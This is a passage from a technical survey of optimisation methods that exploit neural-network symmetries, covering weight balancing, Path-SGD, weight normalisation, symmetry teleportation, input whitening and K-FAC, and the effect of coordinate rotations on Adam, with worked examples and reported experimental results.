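| 101M parameters, Lion | Soft | 24.15 | 24.20 | 58.32 | 23.86 |

The 101M model, a 24-layer ReLU transformer, trained with AdamW for 30,000 steps on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The edit affected only its queries and keys. After the edit, balancing lowered perplexity by 0.374 ± 0.026 (± standard deviation over seeds). Without the edit, balancing raised perplexity by 0.025 ± 0.034, which is no clear difference. The pattern was the same for the 31M model, which has a newer design with SwiGLU, rotary positions and grouped-query attention, and where the edit affected all pairs.

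Balancing brought edited networks back to the level of unedited ones, but it gave unedited networks no worthwhile improvement. These results therefore support using SAGGS to repair an imposed imbalance, not to speed up ordinary training.

Lion is an optimiser that uses only the sign of a combination of current and past gradients. Its edited runs, in which all pairs were rescaled, did very badly and varied widely between seeds. In a smaller test with three seeds and no edit, hard balancing with Lion ended at a perplexity of 30.12 ± 10.56, against about 23.9 for ordinary training. Converting Lion's stored average of past gradients at each correction reduced this to 24.14 ± 0.15. Kim therefore recommends soft balancing when the stored averages are not converted.

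The damage from an edit also depends on depth and on which pairs it affects. In a 48-layer model, the same formula gives a factor of about 12,000 in the last layer. Editing only the queries and keys doubled perplexity there, from 30.3 to 61.5, in runs with two seeds. Balancing combined with a small penalty on imbalance kept perplexity at 30.3.

Kim also tested the effect of rescaling a model partway through training. After training a model with 123.8 million parameters for 10,000 steps, Kim reset the optimiser and trained four copies for another 5,000 steps each. The control copy ended at a perplexity of 20.84. A copy with all pairs rescaled ended at 24.62, although the rescaling had changed its validation loss by less than 0.0001 at the restart. The other two copies received the same rescaling followed by hard or soft balancing, and both ended at 20.85.

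Keeping Adam's averages doesn't solve the problem either. In the 31M model, an edit raised perplexity by 0.277 when the optimiser was reset, by 0.058 when the averages were kept and correctly converted, and by 0.056 when they were kept but not converted. The reset and kept branches also used different learning-rate schedules, so the gap between 0.277 and 0.058 isn't due to the averages alone. Correct averages don't help much because both matrices still share one learning rate, which leaves their relative steps wrong. Soft balancing removed the increase even with unconverted averages.

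Imbalance can also arise without an edit. In Pythia 410M, a publicly released language model, the query and key norms drifted apart during training by a factor of up to about 6 in the deep layers. AdamW's weight decay doesn't correct this drift, because it shrinks both matrices by the same proportion. It is unclear whether the drift does any harm. Pythia's ratio falls between the two final ratios in the 101M model, which were about 1.2 without an edit, where balancing made no difference, and about 20 with one. A ratio that builds up gradually may also matter less than one imposed at the start, because the network learned to predict well as the ratio grew.

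### Balancing every unit

SAGGS applies a single factor to each pair of matrices, but a ReLU layer allows a separate factor for each hidden unit. In *Equi-normalization of Neural Networks*, Stock, Graham and colleagues (2019) choose these factors to balance each unit's incoming and outgoing weights. If the incoming weights have norm p and the outgoing weights have norm q, their method multiplies the incoming weights by √(q/p) and divides the outgoing weights by the same number, so that both norms become √(pq). Balancing one layer changes the norms in neighbouring layers, so the method goes through the layers in turn. They prove that repeated sweeps converge to a unique setting, which has the smallest sum of squared weights that rescaling can reach. During training, they make one sweep after every SGD step and rescale SGD's momentum to match.

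Balancing improved their networks even when no imbalance had been deliberately introduced. On ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, ResNet-18 reached 66.20% accuracy with batches of 32 images and no normalisation inside the network. Equi-normalisation raised this to 69.70%, while batch normalisation, which standardises each layer's values over the batch, reached 68.01%. With batches of 256, batch normalisation reached 71.37% and equi-normalisation 71.14%.

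Differences between the networks could explain why these results seem to conflict with Kim's. Kim's transformers normalise the input to every block, and most of them trained with AdamW. The image networks had a normalisation layer only at the very end and trained with SGD, which is more sensitive to scale. Balancing each unit is also a finer correction than balancing whole matrices. The experiments described here don't separate these explanations.

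Equi-normalisation processes about 12 million numbers per step in ResNet-18, against 636 million for batch normalisation with a batch of 256. Stock and colleagues infer that it should be about 50 times faster, but say this would require specially optimised code. The method also needs skip connections with learned weights, since an identity connection has no weight to absorb the scale. Results were unsatisfactory on the deeper ResNet-50, where learned skip connections make training harder. Stock and colleagues also concede that the smallest sum of squares is probably not the best target for fast training.

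### Changing the step instead of the weights

Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015), in *Path-SGD*, took a different approach four years earlier. Their method leaves the weights where they are and changes the update so that rescaling has no effect on training. A path is a route through the network from one input to one output, and its strength is the product of the weights along it. Rescaling a hidden unit changes individual weights but not the strength of any path. For each weight wᵢ, Path-SGD takes every path through it, multiplies together the squares of the other weights on that path, and adds up the results to get γᵢ. The update is

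wᵢ → wᵢ − η gᵢ/γᵢ

Kim's two-weight example, with the function ab and the loss (ab)²/2, shows why this works. There is only one path, so γ is b² for a and a² for b. At (1, 1) both γ values are 1, so the step is the same as in ordinary gradient descent, and with η = 0.1 it takes the product to 0.81 as before. At (2, ½) the γ values are ¼ and 4, and dividing the gradient (½, 2) by them gives (2, ½). The step leads to (1.8, 0.45), whose product is also 0.81, whereas ordinary gradient descent gives 0.585.

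A deep network has too many paths to add up one by one, but two passes through the layers give the same sums. This adds about as much computation as processing one more training example per batch. Neyshabur and colleagues tested Path-SGD on four image datasets, using networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 units. They unbalanced some networks by rescaling randomly chosen units by factors of around ten. SGD and AdaGrad then did so badly that many of their error curves went beyond the plotted range, while Path-SGD trained exactly as it did from balanced weights. Path-SGD also often learned faster than SGD and AdaGrad when all three started from balanced weights.

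Stock and colleagues later tried Path-SGD on a network that compresses and reconstructs images of digits, but it performed so poorly that they left it out of their charts. One weakness is that the method computes each weight's step as if the others were fixed, although they all change at the same time and share paths. *G-SGD* (2018) criticises Path-SGD for ignoring the dependence between paths, and optimises directly in a space that rescaling doesn't affect. Another weakness is that if b is close to zero in the example, γ for a is too, and dividing by it can turn a small error in a's gradient into a huge step.

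### Separating length from direction

Weight normalisation, which Salimans and Kingma proposed in 2016, stores the weights that feed a unit as a length and a direction:

w = r v/‖v‖

Here r is a learned number and v is a learned vector. Only the direction of v affects the function, so doubling v changes no prediction. Its length does affect training. Let g be the gradient for w, and split it into a part g∥ along v and a part g⊥ perpendicular to it. The chain rule gives a gradient of length ‖g∥‖ for r, up to sign, and (r/‖v‖)g⊥ for v. Converting a small gradient-descent step back to w brings in r/‖v‖ a second time, so the weights move by

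−η [g∥ + (r/‖v‖)² g⊥]

The length of w learns at the ordinary rate η, and its direction learns at η(r/‖v‖)², which is the α² factor from the fixed multiplier with α = r/‖v‖. If r = 1 and ‖v‖ = 2, the direction learns at a quarter of η. Adam with ε = 0 again cancels one of the two factors of r/‖v‖, which leaves a rate of about ηr/‖v‖.

The effective rate also changes during training. Each gradient-descent step on v is perpendicular to v, so by Pythagoras's theorem v gets longer every time:

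‖v‖² → ‖v‖² + η²(r/‖v‖)²‖g⊥‖²

If r stays about the same, the direction therefore changes more and more slowly. This automatic slowdown can be useful, but it can also come too early if v starts short and takes large first steps. Weight decay on v has the opposite effect, because it shortens v and raises the effective rate.

Weight normalisation adds one parameter per unit and a little arithmetic to each forward pass. It doesn't balance a pair of matrices, so one can still have large values of r while the other has small ones. According to Stock and colleagues, it also needs careful layer-by-layer initialisation and a partial form of batch normalisation to perform competitively. In their test of a convolutional network on small images, weight normalisation combined with batch normalisation reached 90.50% accuracy, barely above the 90.32% of batch normalisation alone. Equi-normalisation with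 batch normalisation reached 91.35%.

### Moving to the largest gradient

Balancing aims for weights of equal size. In *Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization*, Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2022) instead look for the equivalent weights with the largest gradient, move there, and continue with gradient descent. They do this at a few scheduled points in training, using gradient ascent to search over the available symmetry. A larger gradient helps because, for very small steps, the loss falls at a rate proportional to the gradient's squared length. Rotating the weights doesn't help gradient descent, because it leaves that length unchanged.

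In the narrow valley from earlier, L = ½(w₁² + 100w₂²), jumping from (1, 0) to (0, 0.1) keeps the loss at ½ but increases the length of the gradient from 1 to 10. At η = 0.01, the descent from (1, 0) takes about 460 steps, while a single step from (0, 0.1) reaches the minimum. Zhao and colleagues prove that one jump is enough for valleys of this kind, because every later point on the path of very small steps also has the largest gradient available at its loss. They also show that gradient descent then moves in the same direction as Newton's method, which uses curvature. But the jump relies on knowing the shape of the valley.

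Rescaling in a network is a harder case because there is no largest gradient. After A is multiplied by c and B divided by c, the squared length of the gradient is ‖G_A‖²/c² + c²‖G_B‖², where G_A and G_B are the original gradients. This grows without limit as c becomes very large or very small. In the two-weight example with η = 0.1, one step from (1, 1) lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.33, while one step from (2, ½) lowers it to 0.17. At (10, 0.1), however, the gradient has length about 10, so the step leads to (9.99, −0.9) and the loss rises to about 40. The search therefore needs a limit on c, or a smaller learning rate after rescaling. In this example the balanced weights have the smallest gradient, so SAGGS and teleportation change the scales in opposite directions.

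Zhao and colleagues report faster convergence for gradient descent and AdaGrad on test functions, small regression networks and the classification of handwritten digits. Their symmetry for nonlinear networks calculates a layer's new weights from the values that reach that layer on the current data, so it preserves the outputs on those data but generally not on other inputs. It therefore isn't a function-preserving reparameterisation by the definition used here. The search also adds computation, since it has to differentiate the gradient.

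A learned optimiser can avoid the search by predicting a good jump. In *Improving Learning to Optimize Using Parameter Symmetries*, Zamir, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained small recurrent networks to choose both the update and the symmetry transformation used for teleportation. On two families of two-dimensional test functions, the learned optimiser consistently did better without teleportation. On a larger task, adding learned momentum improved the teleporting optimiser, but the researchers didn't test learned momentum without teleportation, so the gain may have come entirely from the momentum.

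Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, apply the idea to language models by rotating the gradient and using an optimiser that, unlike gradient descent, responds to rotation. They report reaching the same loss as AdamW with 1.3 to 1.35 times less work. They also found that choosing rotations purely to make the loss fall as fast as possible made training unstable, much as the large value of c did above.

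### When to suspect a scale problem

Scale is worth checking after editing, merging or converting a checkpoint, especially if training resumes with a fresh optimiser. A model with a scale problem typically has the right validation loss at the restart, then falls behind a run from the original weights. Scale needs more care in deep networks and with sign-based optimisers such as Lion. Kim's results give little reason to expect balancing to improve a network that has trained normally from a standard initialisation.

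The first thing to log is log(‖A‖/‖B‖) for every pair in every layer, starting before the first step. The starting value matters because the two matrices may start with unequal norms. In grouped-query attention, for instance, the query heads of a group usually have a larger joint norm than their shared key head. A ratio that is still at its starting value of 2 hasn't drifted. The average over layers can hide a problem in the deepest layers, so the largest value is worth logging too. In ReLU layers, the norms of each unit's incoming and outgoing weights can reveal imbalances that don't show up in the norms of the whole matrices.

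The relative step sizes, ‖ΔA‖/‖A‖ and ‖ΔB‖/‖B‖, show more directly than gradient norms whether one matrix is changing much faster than the other. Gradient norms are harder to interpret because rescaling changes them even when the function stays the same, and two matrices of equal size can still have very different gradients.

No known threshold separates harmless ratios from harmful ones, so the way to check a suspicious ratio is to test it directly. One can copy the checkpoint, balance the copy and convert its stored averages, confirm that the validation loss hasn't changed beyond rounding, and train both versions on the same batches. The test needs several seeds, because in Kim's unedited AdamW runs the difference in perplexity between balanced and ordinary training varied by about 0.03 from one seed to the next.

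## Whitening and centring the inputs of each layer

A layer computes Wh + b from an input vector h. Gradient descent trains W slowly if the entries of h are correlated or stay far from zero, and rescaling can't fix this. Centring subtracts the mean from each entry. Whitening applies a linear map that makes the entries uncorrelated, each with a variance of one. A network can do both without changing its function, because W and b can be adjusted to compensate.

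### Why correlated inputs slow gradient descent

Suppose a linear unit, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, is trained on squared error, and its two inputs each have mean 3 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The inputs are nearly equal on most examples, so raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount hardly changes the output, while raising both changes it a lot. Both inputs are also usually near 3, so raising the weights has much the same effect as raising b.

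The curvature of the loss is the matrix of average products of the inputs, counting the constant 1 that multiplies b as an input. Its rows are (1, 3, 3), (3, 10, 9.9) and (3, 9.9, 10). The table gives the matrix's largest and smallest eigenvalues, and the number of steps gradient descent needs, at its best fixed step size, to guarantee that the parameter error shrinks a hundredfold.

| Inputs | Largest curvature | Smallest curvature | Ratio | Steps |
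|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.8 | 0.091 | 228 | 525 |
| Centred | 1.9 | 0.1 | 19 | 44 |
| Centred and whitened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Centring a layer's inputs removes the overlap between the weights and the bias, and whitening removes the overlap among the weights. In a deep network the gain is smaller, because the curvature also depends on the later layers, and it does not last, because the layer's inputs change as the earlier layers train.

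### The whitened layer

Desjardins, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Natural Neural Networks*, replace the ordinary layer f(Wh + b), where f is the activation function, with

f(V U (h − c) + d)

The vector c is the mean of h, and U is a whitening matrix, so that UΣUᵀ = I, where Σ is the covariance matrix of h. The optimiser trains only V and d. It treats U and c as constants, which come from the data and need updating as h changes. The training method, Projected Natural Gradient Descent (PRONG), repeats these steps:

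1. Train V and d by SGD for T steps.
2. Recover the ordinary weights of each layer, W = VU and b = d − Wc.
3. Estimate the mean and covariance of h from a sample of training data. Set c to the mean, decompose the covariance as Σ = QΛQᵀ, where Q is a rotation and Λ is diagonal, and set U = (Λ + εI)^(−1/2) Qᵀ. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.
4. Reset the trained parameters to V = WU⁻¹ and d = b + Wc, using the new U and c.

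The function doesn't change, because WU⁻¹U(h − c) + b + Wc = Wh + b. This holds for any invertible U and any c, so a poor covariance estimate can slow training but can't change the predictions at the moment of the reset. It also holds for any activation function, as it did for the earlier rotation applied after a ReLU.

The algorithm printed by Desjardins and colleagues has a sign error in the bias term. It gives b = d + Wc, which contradicts their own layer formula and would change the function the network computes. Fujimoto and Ohira (2017) derive the correct reset in *A Neural Network model with Bidirectional Whitening*.

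In the two-input example, with ε = 0, the rows of U are (0.513, 0.513) and (2.236, −2.236). If W = (2, 1) and b = 1, the reset gives V = (2.924, 0.224) and d = 1 + 2·3 + 1·3 = 10. For the input (4, 3), the ordinary unit gives 8 + 3 + 1 = 12. The whitened input is U(1, 0) = (0.513, 2.236). Multiplying it by V gives 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, and adding d also gives 12.

### What happens to the ordinary weights

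Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's value before the activation function, and write E[·] for an average over the data. By the chain rule, the gradient for V is E[δ(h − c)ᵀ]Uᵀ. A gradient-descent step on V changes W = VU by

ΔW = −η E[δ(h − c)ᵀ] UᵀU = −η E[δ(h − c)ᵀ] Σ⁻¹

The last step uses UΣUᵀ = I, which implies UᵀU = Σ⁻¹ when ε = 0. Because U appears twice, as P did in the earlier formula PPᵀ, whitening the inputs multiplies the step on W by the inverse of their covariance. If h has mean zero, E[δhᵀ] is the ordinary gradient for W.

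The bias changes by Δb = −η E[δ] − ΔW c. Together, the weight and bias updates multiply the gradient for all the layer's weights and biases by the inverse of E[h̄h̄ᵀ], where h̄ is h with a constant 1 in front. In the two-input example, E[h̄h̄ᵀ] is the curvature matrix, so one step with η = 1 is enough.

### Natural gradient and Kronecker factors

Desjardins and colleagues derived this layer from the natural gradient, a method that measures the size of a step by how much the network's predicted probabilities change rather than how far the weights move. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the log-probability of a label drawn from the model's own predictions. A layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs has a million weights, so the Fisher matrix for those weights has 10¹² entries.

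A layer's gradient on one example is δhᵀ, so the Fisher entry for the weights Wₖₘ and Wₗₙ is E[δₖδₗhₘhₙ]. Treating δ and h as independent splits this into E[δₖδₗ] E[hₘhₙ], and the whole block becomes a Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, A = E[hhᵀ] and D = E[δδᵀ], with a million entries each. Applying the block's inverse to the layer's gradient G gives D⁻¹GA⁻¹.

K-FAC, which Martens and Grosse introduced in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015), preconditions gradients with these two factors. Its layer-by-layer version reduces to ordinary gradient descent in an equivalent network where both factors are the identity. The whitened layer supplies only the input factor, without accounting for D or any interaction between layers.

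To see how much this omission matters, Desjardins and colleagues trained a small tanh network on shrunken images of handwritten digits, so that they could compute the full Fisher matrix. Whitening only the activations cut the matrix's condition number by more than 95%.

### From the first experiments to recent methods

The main experiments compared PRONG with SGD, batch normalisation and RMSprop, a forerunner of Adam that also divides by a running average of squared gradients. On an eight-layer network that compresses and reconstructs digit images, PRONG needed up to ten times fewer updates than the alternatives. Each pass through the data took 3.2 times as long with PRONG as with SGD, and 2.3 times as long with batch normalisation, but PRONG still reached a given error in less time. The whitening step, which did not use the GPU, took about a third of PRONG's running time.

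The advantage was smaller on convolutional networks, where the method whitens only across feature maps and treats each pixel as a separate sample. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, PRONG and batch normalisation reduced the training error at a similar rate, but PRONG reached a lower test error (7.32% against 8.22%). On ImageNet, periodic whitening was unstable, so Desjardins and colleagues used a variant that also rescales each unit after every update. After 100,000 updates, its error was about 36%, compared with 46% for batch normalisation. But the two finished almost level, at 28.9% and 28.6%, while SGD finished at 32.1%. Desjardins and colleagues described the ImageNet results as preliminary. None of these comparisons included Adam or a transformer, so they don't show how much whitening would help a current language model.

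Later methods avoid the periodic matrix decomposition by learning the map. *Efficient Deep Learning with Decorrelated Backpropagation* (2024) places a matrix in front of each layer that makes the inputs uncorrelated without necessarily giving them equal variance. In *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023), adding decorrelation improved every training algorithm tested on a network with three hidden layers, including ordinary backpropagation. Updating such a matrix changes what the network computes unless the weights after it are adjusted to cancel each update.

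*Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) applies input whitening to language-model pretraining. It limits the size of each weight update ΔW in whitened coordinates, measured as the norm of ΔW C^(1/2), where C describes the spread of the layer's inputs. This is meant to stop a few directions with very large variance from setting the scale of the whole update.

Other recent work whitens the gradients instead of the inputs. *Stochastic optimization methods through statistical whitening* (2026) multiplies an estimate of the average gradient by the inverse square root of the gradients' covariance, and shows that keeping only the diagonal of this covariance gives an optimiser closely related to Adam. Input whitening uses a full inverse because it applies the inverse square root a second time when converting the step back to ordinary weights, a conversion that gradient whitening doesn't need.

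### Diagonal and two-sided versions

A diagonal version centres and scales each input separately and ignores correlations. Lafond, Vasilache and Bottou (2017), in *Diagonal Rescaling For Neural Networks*, also scale each output by the size of its gradient. For the weight from input i to output j, their update is

ΔWⱼᵢ = −η E[δⱼ(hᵢ − cᵢ)] / (E[δⱼ²] var(hᵢ))

The program can apply this directly to W, so it never has to store V or perform a reset. For a layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, the extra work involves about 2,000 numbers, compared with a million in the weight matrix. In the two-input example, centring and scaling the inputs reduces the curvature ratio from 228 to 19. Scaling doesn't contribute to this reduction because the inputs already have equal variance, and the remaining ratio comes from their correlation.

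Batch normalisation also centres and scales, but it acts on Wh + b rather than on h. Unlike the diagonal version, it changes the function during training, because the output for one example depends on the rest of the batch.

Lafond and colleagues found their method fast but unreliable. Many learning rates seemed to work well and then caused divergence with little warning, and a rate low enough to be safe lost most of the gain in speed. They illustrate this with the function ½w₁² + log(e^w₂ + e^−w₂), starting from (3, 3). The curvature along w₂ is only about 0.01 there, so dividing the gradient by the curvature gives a step of about (−3, −101). A learning rate of 0.03 shortens this step, which then ends at about (2.9, 0). Both curvatures are 1 at that point and a full step would reach the minimum, so a learning rate of 0.03 is now far too small.

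The two-sided version whitens the backpropagated gradients δ as well as the inputs. Fujimoto and Ohira add a matrix S after the trained weights, so that the layer computes f(Sᵀ(VU(h − c) + d)), and choose S so that SDSᵀ = I. A gradient-descent step then changes W by −η D⁻¹E[δ(h − c)ᵀ]Σ⁻¹, which has the same form as K-FAC. When S changes, multiplying V and d on the left by (Sᵀ_new)⁻¹Sᵀ_old preserves the function.

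On digit recognition with three hidden layers of 100 units, their method needed fewer updates than PRONG, batch normalisation or SGD, and took about as much time as batch normalisation. All four methods used a learning rate of 0.01, but whitening changes the effective step size, so part of the advantage may have come from larger steps rather than better directions. Desjardins and colleagues had tried whitening both sides earlier and found it generally less stable in deep networks.

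### The rotation that whitening leaves free

Many matrices whiten the same inputs. If UΣUᵀ = I and R is any rotation, then (RU)Σ(RU)ᵀ = RRᵀ = I, so RU whitens them too. As *Clarifying Shampoo* (2026) notes, the whitening matrix is unique only if it has to be symmetric. Principal-component whitening, Λ^(−1/2)Qᵀ, rotates the data onto its principal axes and then scales it along each axis. Symmetric whitening (ZCA), QΛ^(−1/2)Qᵀ, does the same and then rotates the data back towards the original axes. Desjardins and colleagues call their matrix ZCA, but their formula gives principal-component whitening.

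The choice of rotation R makes no difference to gradient descent, because (RU)ᵀRU = UᵀU. It does affect Adam, which normalises the gradient for each entry of V separately. In the two-input example, suppose that w₁ is too large by 1 and that w₂ and b are already correct. The table gives the first step on (w₁, w₂), with Adam's ε set to zero.

| Whitening | Gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Principal-component | −η(1, 0) | −η(2.75, −1.72) |
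| Symmetric | −η(1, 0) | −η(0.73, 0.73) |

Gradient descent changes only the weight that is wrong. Adam's first step uses only the signs of the gradient for V, which are both positive in either case, so it adds the two rows of the whitening matrix. This moves w₂ in opposite directions under the two kinds of whitening. The two kinds therefore train differently, though this calculation doesn't show which trains better, so reports of experiments that use whitening with Adam should give the exact matrix.

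At a refresh, a small change in Σ changes the symmetric matrix only a little, but principal components can swap places or flip sign, and they can turn by a large angle when two variances are nearly equal. Adam's stored averages would then refer to the wrong directions. Symmetric whitening reduces this mismatch but doesn't remove it, so resetting the averages after a large change is safest. SGD with momentum has the same problem. Desjardins and colleagues suspected that not resetting the momentum had contributed to the instability on ImageNet.

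### When preconditioning changes what a network learns

The argument so far concerns speed. In *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning*, Zhang, Moniri and colleagues (2025) use two simplified problems to argue that multiplying by the inverse input covariance also affects which features a network learns.

In one, the labels come from a two-layer linear network, y = B\*A\*x plus noise, where A\* reduces the inputs to a few features. The task is to recover the space of features that A\* picks out. For gradient descent with a fixed step size, they prove that some instances are slow even with unlimited data and white inputs. If the largest eigenvalue of B\*ᵀB\* is a thousand times the smallest, for example, the error in the feature space can shrink by as little as 0.4% a step. They then change the update for the first layer to

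A → A − η (BᵀB)⁻¹ (∂L/∂A) Σ⁻¹

This is a form of K-FAC. Apart from a term due to noise, it multiplies the error by at most 1 − 0.9η at each step, however uneven the eigenvalues are. The guarantee assumes that the starting point is close to the right feature space and that the algorithm refits B by least squares at each step.

The other problem has labels that depend on a single direction β of the input, through a nonlinear function with some linear part. One gradient step on a randomly initialised two-layer network adds a component along the average of yx, which points along Σβ instead of β when data are plentiful. The network therefore gives too much weight to inputs with high variance. If half the inputs have variance 1.9 and half have 0.1, the formula that Zhang and colleagues derive gives a correlation of 0.74 between the learned and true directions, even with unlimited data. Multiplying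 the step by Σ⁻¹ raises the correlation to 1.

In simulations of the linear problem, several methods reduced the training loss but recovered the feature space poorly, and Adam helped only slightly. K-FAC recovered it best, and did much better than the full natural gradient. This weakens the original case for K-FAC, which was that it approximates the natural gradient with less computation.

Zhang and colleagues describe layer-wise preconditioning as "provably necessary", but their worst-case lower bound applies only to gradient descent with a fixed step size. Their result for the nonlinear problem covers a single step. The proofs don't rule out other remedies, and neither problem resembles a deep transformer.

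They also show why normalising the data is not a substitute. If the network trains on Σ^(−1/2)x, it learns the features A\*Σ^(1/2), which are wrong for new data with a different covariance. In their experiment with batch normalisation, the training loss converged but the feature space did not. The whitened layer avoids this problem as long as W = VU is kept unchanged for the new data. Re-estimating U on the new data without resetting V would reintroduce it.

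### Extra linear layers as a preconditioner

Preconditioning can also arise without any statistics of the inputs. Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, replace a weight matrix W with a product W₂W₁. If the inner dimension is large enough, the layer can represent the same functions as before, and one can multiply the matrices together after training. For very small steps, and starting values with W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ, gradient descent on the two factors changes their product by

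ΔW = −η [(WWᵀ)^(1/2) G + G (WᵀW)^(1/2)]

where G is the ordinary gradient for W. Directions in which W is already large receive larger steps. If W starts near zero, these are the directions in which training has already moved, so the effect resembles momentum combined with an adaptive learning rate.

Arora and colleagues found that the extra layer could speed up linear regression when the loss raises errors to a power above 2, and in some experiments it beat the adaptive optimisers AdaGrad and AdaDelta. They found no speedup for ordinary squared error, and earlier work had found a modest slowdown. They also saw faster training after replacing the hidden layers of a nonlinear network with pairs of linear ones. The extra layer's preconditioner depends on the weights rather than on the covariance of the inputs, so there is no reason to expect it to fix correlated inputs in particular.

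### Refresh interval, damping and sample size

A longer refresh interval T saves computation but makes the whitening less accurate. Each refresh requires a matrix decomposition, which takes time proportional to the cube of the layer's width, and disturbs the optimiser's stored averages. Over a long interval, the distribution of the inputs changes and U no longer whitens them. Suppose a direction has variance 0.01 at a refresh, so U stretches it tenfold. If its variance then grows to 1, the curvature along it in the whitened coordinates rises from 1 to 100, and the largest stable learning rate in the squared-error example falls from 2 to 0.02.

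Desjardins and colleagues used an interval of 1,000 updates for their digit-reconstruction network and found that performance could degrade at 100,000. *A Stable Whitening Optimizer for Efficient Neural Network Training* (Frans, Levine and Abbeel, 2025) reports a similar failure in Shampoo, an optimiser that preconditions both sides of each gradient matrix. A simple version tended to diverge when it reused old matrix inverses for long periods.

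The damping constant ε limits how much whitening can amplify the step in any direction. The step along a direction with variance λ is multiplied by 1/(λ + ε), which can't exceed 1/ε. If ε is too small, directions with almost no variance receive enormous steps. A ReLU unit that is always zero is an extreme case. If ε is much larger than every variance, the method becomes gradient descent on centred inputs with a learning rate of η/ε. In the two-input example, the ratio of the two weight curvatures is 1.09 with ε = 0.01, 1.9 with ε = 0.1 and 7.2 with ε = 1. Desjardins and colleagues found that lowering ε often sped up training when the learning rate was small but made training very sensitive when the rate was high, so it makes sense to tune the two together.

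Damping is more awkward in two-sided methods. *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers* (2016) explains that adding a multiple of the identity to the whole Fisher approximation destroys its Kronecker structure, so the inverse no longer splits into two small matrices. Input whitening avoids this problem because it has only one factor to damp.

The sample used to estimate Σ has to be large compared with the layer's width. With 100 samples and 1,000 units, at least 901 of the estimated variances are exactly zero, and ε alone determines the scale in those directions. Even 2,000 samples are too few for an accurate estimate. If the true inputs are already white and the samples are independent, the estimated variances will range from about 0.09 to 2.9, so undamped whitening would make the true variances, which were equal, differ by a factor of more than 30. With 10,000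 samples, the estimates range from about 0.47 to 1.7. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so a language model needs more samples than these figures suggest.

A simple test for all three settings is to compute the covariance of U(h − c) on data not used in the estimate, both just after a refresh and just before the next one. Its eigenvalues should be close to λ/(λ + ε). If they are far from these values just after a refresh, the sample is too small. If they drift before the next one, the interval is too long. Very large eigenvalues are the most urgent problem, because they lower the largest learning rate at which training is stable.

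## Finding a rotation in which Adam works better

Whitening leaves a rotation free, and under Adam the choice of that rotation matters. The valley from earlier, L = ½(w₁² + 100w₂²), has curvatures of 1 and 100 along its two coordinates. Suppose the program instead stores φ₁ = (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and φ₂ = (w₂ − w₁)/√2, which turns the axes by 45 degrees. The loss becomes

L = ½(50.5φ₁² + 99φ₁φ₂ + 50.5φ₂²)

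Both coordinates now have curvature 50.5. A method that scales each coordinate by its own curvature scales both equally, so the condition number stays at 100. Gradient descent at its best step size then needs about 230 steps to guarantee that the distance to the minimum shrinks a hundredfold. In the original coordinates, the same scaling reduces the condition number to 1, and gradient descent reaches the minimum in one step. This works because the original axes are eigenvectors of the curvature matrix, so no term in the loss couples the two coordinates.

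Adam divides by the size of recent gradients, which has a similar effect to dividing by curvature. In the earlier calculation at (1, 1), the slopes along the turned axes were almost equal because the steep direction dominates both. Adam therefore divides them by almost the same amount.

Nobody can compute the curvature eigenvectors of a large network exactly, but researchers can still ask whether Adam works better in the ordinary axes than in random ones, and whether they can use gradients to find even better axes.

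### What random rotations do to training

Maes and colleagues addressed the first question in a NeurIPS 2025 paper. They trained three networks with AdamW: GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on web text, and a vision transformer (22 million parameters) and ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on ImageNet. They applied a random rotation to each network's gradients before AdamW used them, and varied which weights the rotation could mix.

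| Scope of the rotation | Weights it mixes | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Output-wise | Those leading into the same unit | No slowdown in any network, slight gain in GPT-2 |
| Input-wise | Those coming from the same unit | Worse than output-wise in the vision transformer |
| Layer-wise | All those in one weight matrix | Worse again, but better than global |
| Global | All those in the network | GPT-2 16% slower, vision transformer 96% slower, ResNet-50 barely affected |

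The ordinary axes are therefore better than random ones for transformers. The output-wise result suggests that Adam gains little from giving separate step sizes to the weights of a single unit. Most of the benefit seems to come from differences between units and between layers, which broader rotations reduce. After a global rotation, the entries of Adam's v were much more similar, as in the valley with turned axes.

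Rotating one type of layer at a time showed that GPT-2 was most sensitive to rotations of the token embeddings that mixed different tokens. Rotating within each token's vector did no noticeable harm. Maes and colleagues suspect that token frequency is the reason, since a rare token receives few gradients and Adam can compensate only if that token's weights have their own coordinates. The value matrices were also more sensitive than most layers. Rotating them output-wise did at least as much harm as rotating them layer-wise, which fits poorly with the idea that output-wise rotations are harmless.

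The experiments approximated a full random rotation by shuffling the weights into groups of 768 and rotating each group. The slowdown stopped growing at group sizes well below 768. SGD, used as a control, trained GPT-2 equally well with and without the rotation. Changing Adam's β₂ didn't close the gap between rotated and unrotated training. The large runs were too expensive to repeat with several random seeds, so small differences, such as the slight output-wise gain, may be noise.

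In *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry*, Xie, Mohamadi and Li compared rotated Adam with AdaSGD, which follows Adam's rule but uses one step size for all weights. AdaSGD is rotation-equivariant, meaning that rotating the coordinates only rotates its path. On GPT-2, ordinary Adam trained fastest, followed by AdaSGD and then rotated Adam. Using separate step sizes along random axes was therefore worse than using one shared step size. Tripling the learning rate helped only ordinary Adam.

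These rotations mix weights in ways that no symmetry of the network allows, and rotations that are symmetries behave differently. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, the task was to recover a matrix as a product of two factors. Rotating both factors together leaves the product unchanged, and a random rotation of this kind made no systematic difference to recovery (−0.008 ± 0.017 over twelve problems). If the starting weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, the rotated start is exactly as likely as the original, so no fixed rotation can be best on average over starting points. The same argument applies to a rotation of the residual stream if the initial weights are Gaussian with equal variances and the normalisation has no gains. To help on average, such a rotation has to depend on the weights or the gradients.

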